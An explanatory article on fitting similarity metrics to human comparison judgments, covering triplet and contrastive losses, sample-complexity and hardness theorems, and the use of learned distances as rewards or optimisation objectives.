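# Learning similarity metrics from human comparisons and using them as optimisation objectives

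## How comparisons become distances, and distances become objectives

Learning a similarity metric from human comparisons means fitting a distance function to people's answers about which things are alike. For example, a viewer might look at three pictures and pick the two that belong together. A fitting procedure then gives each item a list of numbers, which serve as its coordinates in a space, and adjusts them until items that people find alike lie close together and items that they find unlike lie far apart. The function that assigns the numbers is called an embedding. The distance between the points is the learned metric, though it need not satisfy every axiom of a mathematical metric.

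Psychologists built the first methods of this kind to map how people perceive things such as colours and tones, and researchers interpreted the maps by eye. More recent work also uses the distance as an objective, a quantity that an algorithm minimises or maximises while producing an image, a robot's movement or a text. An objective has to meet a stricter standard than a map because an algorithm searching for the smallest distance will act on any error in the distance function, while a person reading a map can overlook a badly placed point.

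### The questions people answer

Four kinds of question are in use. In the table, D(A,B) stands for the distance between items A and B.

| Judgment | Question | What one answer fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Are A and B the same or different? Or: how alike are they, from 1 to 7? | D(A,B) is small, or large, or near some value |
| Triplet | Is B or C more like A? (Answer: B) | D(A,B) < D(A,C) |
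| Odd-one-out | Which of A, B and C is least like the others? (Answer: C) | D(A,B) < D(A,C) and D(A,B) < D(B,C) |
| Four-item | Are A and B more alike than C and D? (Answer: yes) | D(A,B) < D(C,D) |

The formats can be partly converted into one another. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) explains that one odd-one-out choice counts as two triplet judgments. The choice doesn't show which of the two remaining items is nearer to the odd one. Ranking m items by their likeness to a reference gives m(m−1)/2 triplet judgments, or 45 for ten items. A triplet judgment is a four-item judgment in which the two pairs share an item.

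One reason to ask people for comparisons instead of scores is that scores are hard to interpret. In direct magnitude estimation, an older procedure in the study of perception, observers state numbers whose ratios should match the ratios of their sensations. The psychologist Roger Shepard objected that an unknown response function converts the sensation into the number. Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019) explain in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* that a comparison depends much less on that function, which also makes it easier to pool answers from many people. One person may give a score of 7 where another gives 5, yet both can agree that B is nearer to A than C is. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) adds that people can answer a triplet question without conscious access to a degree of similarity. A "same or different?" question partly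 restores the problem, because each person must choose a threshold. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) chose three-way questions for this reason in *SIRL*, a method for teaching robots what matters in a movement.

Each human comparison carries little information, at most one bit for a triplet. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of items, which is why Marjieh, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity*, look for a full substitute for human judgments.

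Similarity judgements also depend on context, and a single fixed distance cannot always capture this. In *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025), participants judged chrome similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, and dissimilar when it was tin. A fixed distance can fit both answers if moonstone is farther from chrome than tin is but nearer than paper is. Other patterns are impossible to fit. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) observe in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* that a tomato may be grouped with a lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because both can serve as projectiles. If the third item changes which property people attend to, they may answer that A is more like B than C, that C is more like A than B, and that B is more like C than A. Together, these answers require D(A,B) < D(A,C) < D(B,C) < D(A,B), which no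 symmetric distance can satisfy in any number of dimensions.

### From scaling to encoders

Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, credits the psychometrician Warren Torgerson with the first fully workable method for drawing such maps, in 1952. Torgerson's method relied on the numerical values of the dissimilarities. Shepard, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, dropped that requirement. *The Analysis of Proximities* (Shepard, 1962) describes a program that recovers a configuration of points even when the data are an unknown increasing or decreasing function of the distances between them. The program first converged on 17 March 1961.

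His colleague Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, turned the idea into a problem of statistical fitting. Let δ be the dissimilarity that people report for a pair, d the distance between the two points on the map, and g any increasing function. Kruskal's measure of misfit, which he called stress, is, up to a square root,

stress = Σ (d − g(δ))² / Σ d²

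where both sums run over all pairs. The procedure alternates: it holds the points still and finds the best g, then holds g still and moves the points. The denominator is there to stop the whole map from shrinking to a single point, a danger that returns in every later objective. The method also showed what a map could reveal. Fed with similarity judgments among 14 colours, it places them on a circle, with violet beside red, although the wavelengths themselves lie on a line.

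Nonmetric scaling needs a ranking of all pairs, and building that ranking from triplet judgments would take on the order of n² log n answers for n items. Ordinal embedding, as computer scientists have called the problem since the 2000s, uses whatever triplets are available to find points that violate as few answers as possible. The number of violations changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient, which is why practical methods minimise a smoother penalty. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues, 2019) compared ten of these methods in about 500 experiments on 15 datasets. Simple methods that move the points directly by gradient descent beat more elaborate ones, including the authors' own neural network, apparently because the simple methods seldom get stuck in poor solutions. The triplets came largely from known distances between data points,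 so the results are better evidence of how well the methods optimise than of how well they handle human answers.

Ordinal embedding places only the items that appear in the judgments. A new picture has no position until someone compares it with others, so an algorithm that generates new pictures cannot use the embedding. An encoder solves this problem. It is a neural network that computes the coordinates from the raw input. Siamese networks, which pass two inputs through identical copies of one encoder, date from 1993. Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun trained an encoder so that distance in its output approximated the "semantic" distance between inputs (*Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, 2005). *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) extended the design to three inputs at a time. The neural network in the comparison by Vankadara and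 colleagues could not place new items in this way, because its inputs were arbitrary code numbers for the items.

### The objectives

For same-or-different labels, the standard objective comes from Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*. Let Y be 0 for a similar pair and 1 for a dissimilar pair, and let D be the ordinary distance between the two outputs of the encoder. The contrastive loss is

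L = (1 − Y) · ½ D² + Y · ½ (max(0, m − D))²

The loss pulls the two items in a similar pair together at any distance. A dissimilar pair adds to the loss only when its items are closer than m, which pushes them apart until they reach that distance. Without the term for dissimilar pairs, the encoder could reach zero loss by sending every input to the same point, a failure known as collapse.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much the labels determine which differences affect the distance. Hadsell and colleagues took images of handwritten 4s and 9s and added copies shifted sideways by three or six pixels. When only images with similar pixels were labelled as similar, the encoder grouped the digits into five clusters, one for each horizontal position. When shifted copies of the same image were also labelled as similar, the clusters disappeared and position no longer mattered. These labels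 came from prior knowledge, but human labels enter the formula in the same way.

For triplet judgments the usual choice is the triplet hinge loss. If a person judges B closer to A than C is, then

L = max(0, m + D(A,B) − D(A,C))

The margin m is an absolute radius in the pair loss, but in the triplet loss it is the amount by which C must be farther from A than B is. People therefore don't have to judge how far apart two items are in absolute terms. The triplet loss also penalises collapse, because three identical points have a loss of m. Some methods use the squared distance for D, and others use the distance itself. An odd-one-out choice has no reference item, so Bobu and colleagues apply the loss twice, with each member of the chosen pair as the reference in turn, and add the results.

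A hinge treats an answer as a constraint that either holds or fails. The probabilistic version treats it as the outcome of a noisy decision. In stochastic triplet embedding, a method from 2012, the chance that a person picks B is

P(B) = exp(−D(A,B)) / (exp(−D(A,B)) + exp(−D(A,C)))

with D the squared distance. This is the form of the Bradley–Terry model, in which each option has a strength and wins in proportion to it. Here the strength of an option falls with its distance from A. Two options equally far from A each have a chance of one half, and a clear difference in distance makes the answer nearly certain. Fitting means choosing points that make the observed answers as probable as possible, which comes to minimising log(1 + exp(D(A,B) − D(A,C))) for each answer. That function is a rounded hinge without a flat part. A variant replaces the exponential with a curve that has a heavier tail.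 The penalty for a violated answer then grows only with the logarithm of the distances, and one stray answer disturbs the map less.

For odd-one-out choices Zheng and colleagues extend the same idea to three options. They measure the similarity S of two items by the dot product of their vectors, that is, by multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up. The chance that a person picks the pair (A,B) as the most alike is

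P(A,B) = exp(S(A,B)) / (exp(S(A,B)) + exp(S(A,C)) + exp(S(B,C)))

an expression known as a softmax over the three pairs. With similarities of 2, 1 and 0 the chances are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Zheng and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance in place of the dot product and found it slightly worse. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, keep the softmax but estimate a range of plausible values for every coordinate instead of a single number.

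### One judgment on a line

For example, a map places three items on a line, with A at 0, B at 2 and C at 1, but a person judges B to be more similar to A than C is. The map contradicts this judgement because it places C closer to A. The squared distances are D(A,B) = 4 and D(A,C) = 1, so with a margin of 1 the triplet loss is 1 + 4 − 1 = 4.

Gradient descent moves each point against the slope of the loss. The slope is 2(C − B) for A, 2(B − A) for B and −2(C − A) for C, so the starting slopes are −2, 4 and −2. With a step size of 0.1, A moves up by 0.2, B moves down by 0.4 and C moves up by 0.2. The table below shows the path that results from repeating this calculation. Its last column gives the probability that the probabilistic model would assign to the answer "B" at each set of positions.

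| Steps | A | B | C | D(A,B) | D(A,C) | Loss | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.96 | 1 | 1.96 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.32 | 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.264 | 1.112 | 1.624 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0 | 76% |

After two steps the distances are in the right order, but the loss is still 0.83 because the gap between them, 0.17, is smaller than the margin. A third step widens the gap past the margin, and this answer then stops changing the positions. With the probabilistic loss, it would keep changing them by smaller and smaller amounts. When an encoder computes the positions, training uses the same gradients to update the network's weights, so one person's answer also moves items that nobody has judged.

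### What the answers leave free

The single answer in the example holds with A at 0, B at 1 and C at either 1.1 or 100. More answers narrow the possibilities, but they can never fix the map completely, because moving, rotating, reflecting or enlarging the whole map changes none of the comparisons. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) proves that these are the only changes still possible in the ideal case, where the items densely fill a connected region of space and every comparison agrees with the true distances. With a finite set of items, even the ratios between distances can still vary somewhat.

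The margin does not fix the absolute scale, because stretching the line by a factor of 2.5 after the second step above would multiply the gap by 6.25 and bring the loss to zero without changing the order. The scale has to come from an assumption. One option is to confine all points to a sphere of radius 1. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, prove that complete triplet comparisons then determine the points up to rotation and reflection in the limit of many items. Another option is to assume how people err. If the probability of an answer depends on the difference between two distances through a known formula, then the frequency of disagreement carries information about size. *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (2019) uses this approach and aims to recover the points together with their scale. The accuracy of that scale depends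 on how well the assumed formula describes people's answers.

Squaring every distance hardly matters for a map, but it often matters for an objective. Suppose an algorithm is searching for something close to two references, P and Q. Candidate X lies at distance 1 from P and 3 from Q, and candidate Y lies at 2.2 from each. The distances add up to 4 for X and 4.4 for Y, so minimising their sum selects X. The squared distances add up to 10 for X and 9.68 for Y, so minimising their sum selects Y. Squaring preserves the order of all distances, so both versions fit the human answers equally well, and those answers can't be used to choose between them. The same problem arises whenever an objective weighs distance against something else, such as cost or image quality.

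### Similarity and preference

A similarity judgment concerns how alike two outcomes are, while a preference judgment concerns which is better. Two ruined photographs can be very similar, and a learned similarity metric will then place them close together without showing that both are bad. A reward model, by contrast, is a learned function that scores how good an outcome is.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a household robot that brings coffee. On some days its owner wants the mug carried close to the table, in case it slips, and on other days well above it. Height above the table matters in both cases, so two people with opposite preferences could agree on which movements are alike, and one set of similarity answers could serve both. However, some participants in the same study struggled to trade off one feature of a movement against another, and Bobu and colleagues concede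 that similarity answers might not be wholly free of preference.

Preference models and triplet models both use the Bradley–Terry form, which can obscure the difference between them. The strength of an option is exp(R) in a preference model, where R is its reward, and exp(−D) in a triplet model, where D is its distance from the reference item. D is undefined without a reference, so a learned metric can stand in for a judgment of quality only if someone supplies an example of what is good.

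### Four uses of a learned distance

When the distance D is used as a loss, the optimiser changes an output x, or the network that produces x, to reduce D(x, r), the distance from x to a reference r. D must therefore have a usable gradient at every point the optimiser visits. If the loss has one reference and no other term, replacing D with any increasing function of D changes the optimiser's path but not the best output.

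The distance D can serve as a reward by measuring how far an outcome x is from an example g that someone has marked as good. The reward is then −D(x, g) or another decreasing function of the distance. A system that learns by trial and error, such as a robot, needs only this score, not its gradient. When the outcomes are videos, computing D may involve optimal transport, which matches the moments of one video to those of another so that the total difference between matched moments is as small as possible.

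When a learned distance is used to measure variety, the algorithm looks for solutions far from those already found. One version averages the distance to the nearest earlier solutions. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses another, which divides the embedding space into cells and keeps the best solution in each. The sizes of the distances matter because they determine how many cells a region receives. Rotating the embedding also matters, even though it leaves the distances unchanged, because it changes which solutions share a cell.

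A reward model can take the embedding φ as its input features and learn preferences from them. Bobu and colleagues write the reward as R(φ(x)), fitting φ to similarity judgments and R to preference judgments. This use depends least on the scale and orientation of φ, because R can stretch and rotate the coordinates. But if φ maps two outcomes to the same point when they differ in a way people care about, no later training of R can separate them.

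### Triplet accuracy and the human ceiling

The usual test of a learned metric is triplet accuracy, the share of held-out human judgments that its distances predict correctly. *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (2020) describes how to apply this test to any model that yields distances, by breaking more complicated answers into triplets and checking each. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) uses a matching measure for odd-one-out choices among three images. It takes the dot product of each pair of images, selects the pair with the highest value and counts how often the remaining image is the one people rejected. Guessing gives 50% on triplets and 33% on odd-one-out choices, so the two figures are not comparable.

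Accuracy depends only on the order of the distances. Squaring them all changes no prediction, so candidates X and Y above can swap ranks without affecting accuracy.

Accuracy also cannot reach 100%, because people disagree. If 14 of 20 people give the same answer to a question, the best possible prediction is right 70% of the time. The human ceiling is the average, over all questions, of the share of people who gave the most common answer. To estimate it, Zheng and colleagues put 1,000 odd-one-out questions to workers 25 times each and kept the 614 that still had at least 20 answers after quality control. The ceiling was 67.3%, and their model reached 63.7%. Guessing would give 33%, so the model achieved about 89% of the possible improvement over guessing.

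Published ceilings need careful interpretation because papers calculate them differently. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), an embedding of 30 items predicted 75% of held-out triplets, equal to the average agreement between participants. If that agreement is the chance that two people give the same answer, the ceiling for a model could be anywhere from 75% to about 85%, because a model can always give the majority answer.

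Too few repetitions, by contrast, make the estimated limit on accuracy too high. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* (2024) collected four answers for each triplet. All four agreed in 47% of cases, three agreed in 36%, and the remaining 17% were evenly split. On average, then, the majority answer received 82% of the responses, while the model's accuracy on test data was 77%. But four tosses of a fair coin would give an average majority share of 69%, even though no model can be expected to predict the tosses with more than 50% accuracy. The model may therefore be closer to the real limit than the five-point gap implies.

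## How many judgments a metric needs

Suppose a researcher has n items and wants a metric that predicts people's answers to new triplet questions about those items with 95% accuracy. The number of labelled triplets needed is called the sample complexity of the problem.

In the simplest version, the items have unknown true positions in a space of d dimensions. A person answers randomly drawn triplets, always in agreement with the true distances. A learner receives m of these answers and looks for positions that fit them. Its error rate ε is the share of further triplets, drawn in the same way, for which the fitted positions predict the wrong answer. An unlucky draw can mislead any learner, so a guarantee only has to hold with high probability, such as 95%. The learner only has to predict answers, not recover the true positions.

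The error rate is an average over triplets like the ones people judged. An algorithm that optimises the metric may move towards outputs that rarely appeared in those triplets, and the metric can be badly wrong about these outputs even if its error rate is low.

### Counting patterns of answers

The main tool for finding the sample complexity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of questions for which every pattern of answers is possible. Within such a set, a learner can't use the answers to some questions to predict the answers to the others.

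Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, illustrate this with pictures of a cat, a rat, a plane and a train, placed on a line. If people are asked whether the plane or the train is more like the cat, and then the same about the rat, all four pairs of answers are possible, because each animal can go next to either vehicle. But three questions about the cat alone can depend on each other. If people say that the rat is more like the cat than the plane is, and that the plane is more like the cat than the train is, then under any distance function the rat must also be nearer to the cat than the train is. The first two answers therefore settle the third question, whether the rat or the train is more like the cat.

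For a family of distance functions with VC dimension V, a learner needs on the order of V/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors. That many labels always suffice, and for some distributions of triplets, no learner can succeed with far fewer.

If the distance function can be anything that satisfies D(A,B) = D(B,A), V is of order n². V must be less than n² because, in any set of n² questions, at least one item is the reference in n or more of them. Suppose we draw a dot for every item and join two dots whenever a question compares those two items with that reference. With at least n lines among n dots, some of the lines must form a loop. The answers can't make each item on the loop closer to the reference than the next, for the same reason that the three answers about the cat were impossible. Alon and colleagues also construct a set of (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 questions for which every combination of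 answers is possible. Requiring the distance to obey the axioms of a metric doesn't lower the order of V, because the distances in this construction already obey them.

Euclidean distance in d dimensions is much more restrictive. Here V is of order nd, or n² if d is larger than n. The proof treats all n·d coordinates as unknowns. The answer to a triplet question is then the sign of

D(A,B)² − D(A,C)²

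which is a polynomial of degree 2 in the coordinates. With A at 0, B at 2 and C at 1 on a line, it equals 4 − 1 = 3, and the positive sign means that C is nearer. Each such polynomial divides the space of all possible arrangements into a part where B is nearer and a part where C is nearer. Together, m polynomials cut that space into cells, and all arrangements in one cell give the same m answers. A theorem that Hugh Warren published in 1968 limits the number of cells to

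(8e · m / nd)^(nd)

where e is about 2.718. The number of conceivable answer patterns is 2^m, which grows faster. Once m exceeds roughly 7.3 times nd, there are more patterns than cells, so at least one pattern fits no arrangement.

A second construction shows that V can't be much smaller than nd. It uses d of the items as landmarks, each placed one unit along its own axis. For every other item, the questions are whether it is nearer to landmark 1 or landmark 2, to landmark 1 or landmark 3, and so on. If the item's first coordinate is ½, a second coordinate of 0 puts it nearer to landmark 1 than to landmark 2, and a second coordinate of 1 does the reverse. The other coordinates work the same way. Each of the n − d remaining items can therefore have any pattern of d − 1 answers, regardless of the answers for the others. Roughly speaking, an item has d coordinates, and determining them takes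 about d answers.

The same bounds hold for four-item judgments, even though there are about n⁴ possible four-item questions and only about n³ triplets. They also hold, with at most an extra logarithmic factor, when people choose the nearest of several options instead of two.

### An example with 1,854 objects

Zheng and colleagues fitted their model of odd-one-out choices to 1,854 everyday objects. The table applies the formulas to a set of that size, with a 50-dimensional embedding.

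| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Different sets of three objects | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | about 1.06 billion |
| Order of labels for an arbitrary distance | n² | about 3.4 million |
| Order of labels for Euclidean distance | nd | about 93,000 |

Each set of three allows one odd-one-out question or three triplet questions. The Euclidean figure is about one label for every 11,000 sets, which is why learning such a metric from people may be practical.

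However, the formulas leave out constant factors, so 93,000 isn't an estimate of how many labels to collect. The landmark construction shows that the VC dimension is at least 88,396, while Warren's theorem only shows that it is below about 680,000. The number of labels also depends on the target error ε. At 5%, nd/ε is already 1.85 million before any constant is included. These guarantees cover even the least favourable way of drawing triplets, and real collections may need far fewer labels.

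The formulas are more reliable for proportions than for absolute numbers. Alon and colleagues trained an image network on up to 100,000 triplets about 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pictures and measured the gap between its error on the training triplets and on new ones. After they rescaled the predicted curve by a constant, it stayed within a factor of two of the measured gaps. The triplet answers came from distances computed by another network, so the experiment did not include the inconsistencies of human judges.

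### When the differences are clear

Many questions are easier than the theory above assumes. If C is much farther from A than B is, a rough map will get the answer right. We can therefore count only triplets in which the larger distance is more than 1 + α times the smaller one, where α is a relative margin. With α = 0.2, the larger distance must be over 20% greater. Because this margin is a ratio, unlike the fixed margin in the triplet loss, enlarging the map doesn't affect it.

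Alon and colleagues showed that on the order of n log n/α² labels are enough under this condition, whatever the dimension, and asked whether the logarithm was necessary. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues showed that it is not in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (September 2026). They proved that the VC dimension is at most of order n/α² for α between 0 and 1, and of order n for larger margins. They also proved that no better bound is possible when α is at least both 1/√n and 1/√d.

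The upper bound comes from squeezing the whole embedding onto a single line:

1. Suppose an embedding satisfies a set of triplets with margin α, in however many dimensions. Pick a random direction and keep only each item's position along it. A triplet keeps its order with a probability of at least (2/π) · arctan(1 + α), which is at least ½ + α/5. For α = 0.2 the chance is about 56%.
2. Embeddings on a line have a VC dimension of order n only. For any set of questions of order n/ε² or larger, there is therefore a pattern of answers that no arrangement on a line matches in more than a share ½ + ε of cases. Random answers will do.
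3. Now suppose that embeddings with margin α could produce every pattern of answers to such a set. They could then produce the pattern from step 2, and by step 1 some line would match at least ½ + α/5 of it. If ε is smaller than α/5, this is a contradiction.

The number of questions with completely free answers therefore can't exceed order n/α². This limit doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, because 56% is as good a result for a projection from 5,000 dimensions as for one from five.

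For the 1,854 objects the effect of the margin looks like this, once more without constants:

| Relative margin α | n/α² | Smaller or larger than nd at d = 50? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185,400 | larger |
| 0.2 | 46,350 | smaller |
| 0.5 | 7,416 | smaller |
| 1 | 1,854 | smaller |

The two expressions are equal at α = 1/√50, or about 0.14. Below that point, the margin is too small to improve on the bound of nd.

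In simulations by Arvanitakis and colleagues, the missing constant was close to 1. They scattered 100, 300 or 1,000 points in 50 dimensions, used margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and fitted embeddings to between 100 and 100,000 triplets. When they plotted the error against mα²/n, all nine curves coincided, and the error approached zero once mα²/n reached about 1. Using 16, 64 or 256 dimensions for the embedding made almost no difference, except that 16 were slightly too few when the margin was small.

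These simulated answers were never wrong, and the test questions had a clear margin. Human data contain many close calls, such as whether a violin or a sofa is more like a lemon. People disagree most on questions like this, and the margin bound excludes them. An optimiser often has to choose between two candidates at almost the same distance from its reference, and the bound does not cover those choices.

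### Too few dimensions

If the number of labels needed grows with d, fitting fewer dimensions reduces it, but can leave accuracy little better than guessing. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo proved this in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (May 2026). For every D of at least 240 and every ε, there is a set of triplets that some embedding in D dimensions satisfies completely, while no embedding in cD dimensions or fewer satisfies more than a share ½ + ε. The constant c is below 1 and shrinks in proportion to ε². Placing items at random on a line, without using the labels, already gives 50% accuracy.

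The difficult triplets again come from tossing a coin to answer each question, this time for about Dn/240 random questions. If D is small compared with √n, the questions are spread so thinly that their answers almost never contradict one another, and D dimensions are enough to fit them all. Embeddings with far fewer dimensions have a VC dimension far below the number of answers, so they can't match the coin tosses much better than chance.

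This result describes the worst case, and human similarity judgments differ from it in at least two ways. People share ideas about what makes things alike, so their answers are not purely random. The proof also requires √n to be much larger than 240, so it applies only to collections of far more than 57,600 items, and the 1,854 objects fall well short of that.

Simulations show a gentler decline. Arvanitakis and colleagues placed 1,000 points on a sphere in 128 to 1,024 dimensions and fitted embeddings of various sizes to a million triplets. Embeddings with about 5% of the true dimension were still around 72% accurate, close to the theoretical estimate of ½ + √0.05. They compare this with published tests of six text encoders on 26 tasks, in which deleting a random half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10%, and accuracy fell quickly only after about 90% were deleted.

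Accuracy can stay near its floor over a wide range of small values of d, so a researcher who doubles d and sees no improvement can't conclude that the metric has captured everything. Comparing accuracy with the human ceiling gives a better indication. If accuracy is flat and well below the ceiling, the metric may still have too few dimensions.

### Hard to compute in the worst case

Even with enough labels and dimensions, an algorithm may not be able to find the right positions. Arvanitakis and colleagues also studied what happens when a few answers contradict the rest. They proved that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard for every ε above zero to distinguish a set of triplets for which some embedding satisfies a share of at least 1 − ε from a set for which no embedding satisfies more than ½ + ε. So if the conjecture is true and P does not equal NP, no polynomial-time algorithm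 can guarantee an accuracy above 50%, even when a nearly perfect embedding exists on a single line and the algorithm is allowed more dimensions.

The proof turns a ranking problem into a triplet problem. The input to the ranking problem is a list of demands of the form "u must come before v", and the task is to find an order that meets as many as possible. The proof adds one extra item S and replaces each demand with the triplet "S is more like u than v". Any embedding then ranks the items by distance from S, and it satisfies a triplet exactly when that ranking meets the corresponding demand. Earlier work had shown that, under the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better result than a random order in this ranking problem. The difficulty depends on contradictions among the demands, because ordinary sorting methods quickly find a perfect order when all the demands are consistent.

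Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, and it was still open when the hardness theorem appeared. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture, roughly, as saying that a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. That proof meets the theorem's condition, although Aaronson added that people had only just begun trying to understand it.

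Practical methods improve a starting embedding step by step until no small change helps, which is called a local optimum, rather than trying to find the best possible embedding. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* that even finding a local optimum is hard in the worst case. This holds both for maximising the number of satisfied triplets, weighted by importance, and for minimising the triplet loss. The triplet loss result covers embeddings on a line and simple linear models. For some inputs, the number of steps gradient methods need grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

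The construction for the line starts from the problem of dividing the nodes of a weighted network into two groups so that moving any single node to the other group would not increase the total weight of the connections between the groups. Heavily weighted triplets hold three special items X, Y and Z in place and force every node into one of two segments, one on each side of X. For each connection between nodes u and v, a lighter triplet states that u is more like X than like v, which holds exactly when u and v are on opposite sides of X. A local optimum of the embedding therefore solves the network problem, for which researchers already knew inputs that make local search take exponentially many steps.

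### Why training usually works anyway

These methods work much better in practice than the theorems suggest. Arvanitakis and colleagues note that popular methods usually brought the training error close to zero in Vankadara and colleagues' comparison of ordinal embedding methods. When Yan and colleagues ran local search on their own hard inputs, it followed the exponentially long path from one particular starting point but usually finished quickly from a random one. Nobody has proved that random starts are enough in general.

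A local search can take exponentially many moves only if the answers' weights differ enormously, which is not normally true of human judgments. If every answer counts equally and the objective is the number of satisfied triplets, each improving move raises that number by at least one, so a search over m answers stops after at most m moves. This argument doesn't cover the triplet loss, which can fall by arbitrarily small amounts, and it doesn't rule out a poor local optimum.

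Extra dimensions also make fitting easier. Arvanitakis and colleagues generated a million triplets about 4,000 items and answered them at random, and gradient descent satisfied all of them once the embedding had enough dimensions. No metric could predict new random answers with more than 50% accuracy, so a perfect fit to the training answers is not evidence of a good metric.

### Positions, linear maps and encoders

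All the bounds so far contain n because the learner chooses a separate position for each item. This also means that new items have no position. A learner can avoid both problems by computing positions from features it already has, such as the 512 numbers a pretrained image network produces for each picture.

The simplest way to do so is a linear map, a d × p table of numbers that turns p features into d coordinates. The counting argument for Euclidean distance still works, because each answer is the sign of a degree-2 polynomial in the unknowns, which are now the entries of the table. The VC dimension is therefore at most of order dp, however many items there are. The bound also applies to items that nobody has judged, if future questions come from the same source as the earlier ones.

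An even smaller family only gives each feature a weight in the squared distance. An answer is then the sign of a weighted sum with p unknown weights, so the VC dimension is at most p. The options compare as follows for 1,854 objects, 512 features and 50 dimensions.

| What the learner fits | Unknown numbers | Covers new items? |
|---|---|---|
| A position for every object | 92,700 | No |
| A linear map from features to positions | 25,600 | Yes |
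| One weight per feature | 512 | Yes |

Distances of the last two kinds are called Mahalanobis or linear metrics. Alon and colleagues cite work on how many labels it takes to learn these metrics, by Verma and Branson (2015) and, for labels with errors, Wang and Tan (2018). They point out that these metrics are only part of the class their own bounds cover.

Arvanitakis and colleagues tried a linear map on 512 features of up to 5,000 photographs. For the same value of mα²/n, the errors were well below those in their simulations with separate positions. Adding photographs while holding mα²/n fixed reduced the error further, because more triplets then constrained the same linear map. The test was favourable because the correct answers came from distances between the same features. Choosing from a small family of distances reduces the number of labels needed, but human answers may depend on something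 the features lack, and more labels won't remove the resulting error.

This comparison doesn't cover a deep encoder, whose weights all change in training. It may have millions of weights, and a bound based on counting them would be useless. Alon and colleagues instead assume that the network can place the n items anywhere in d dimensions, and count only those arrangements. That makes nd the relevant number for an encoder too, but only for new questions about the same n items. How well an encoder places new pictures depends on its architecture and earlier training, and the theory makes no assumptions about either.

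If the items fall into k classes of near-identical items and a pretrained network can sort them, Alon and colleagues suggest applying the bounds to the classes. This replaces n with the much smaller k, which also reduces the number of judgments needed.

### Disagreement and repeated questions

People make mistakes and disagree, so no embedding will fit all their answers. The guarantee is then relative to the best embedding in the family. If that embedding is wrong on 20% of new answers, a learner with ε = 5% must be wrong on at most 25%. The number of labels rises from order nd/ε to order nd/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many labels instead of twice as many. For the 1,854 objects, nd/ε² at ε = 5% is about 37 million, so a worst-case guarantee can require far more labels than a study could feasibly collect.

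A researcher who can collect a fixed number of answers can ask many different questions once each or fewer questions several times. Repetition makes each label more reliable, but slowly. If each person gives the more common answer with a probability of 70%, a majority vote gives it 78% of the time with three people and 84% with five. Tripling the number of answers per question therefore removes only about a quarter of the errors. Using the two extra answers for different questions about the same items would also help to correct a mistake, because the fitting procedure combines all the answers about an item, and it would add new comparisons. The bounds count independently drawn questions, errors included, and don't require labels to be cleaned by voting.

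That favours spending most of the budget on different questions. A smaller set of questions still needs to be repeated, because the human ceiling can't be estimated without repeated judgments.

### Choosing the next question

Random questions become wasteful as the map improves, because most of their answers are already predictable. In adaptive querying, the algorithm chooses each question based on earlier answers. Jamieson and Nowak studied this for triplet judgments in their 2011 paper *Low-dimensional embedding using adaptively selected ordinal data*.

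Sorting shows how many questions adaptive choice can save. Ranking 1,853 objects by their similarity to one reference object involves about 1.7 million possible triplet questions. An algorithm that repeatedly compares each new object with the middle of the remaining places in the list needs only about 17,500, because every answer rules out half of those places. If the objects are points in a low-dimensional space, even fewer questions can be enough, because the answers for one reference restrict the answers for its neighbours. For n items arranged on a tree, Alon and colleagues report that the best adaptive methods need order n log n questions. They leave open how much adaptive choice would improve their bounds when questions have to go out in batches, as they usually do in crowdsourcing.

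Adaptive methods are often designed to recover the whole arrangement of points as well as to achieve a low error rate, and the guarantees can then require a very large number of answers. Alon and colleagues quote a guarantee for *Landmark Ordinal Embedding*, the method that also estimates the scale of the map, that order d⁸ n log n noisy answers are enough to recover the points approximately. With 50 dimensions, d⁸ alone is about 39 trillion. Someone who only needs to predict most answers can manage with far fewer.

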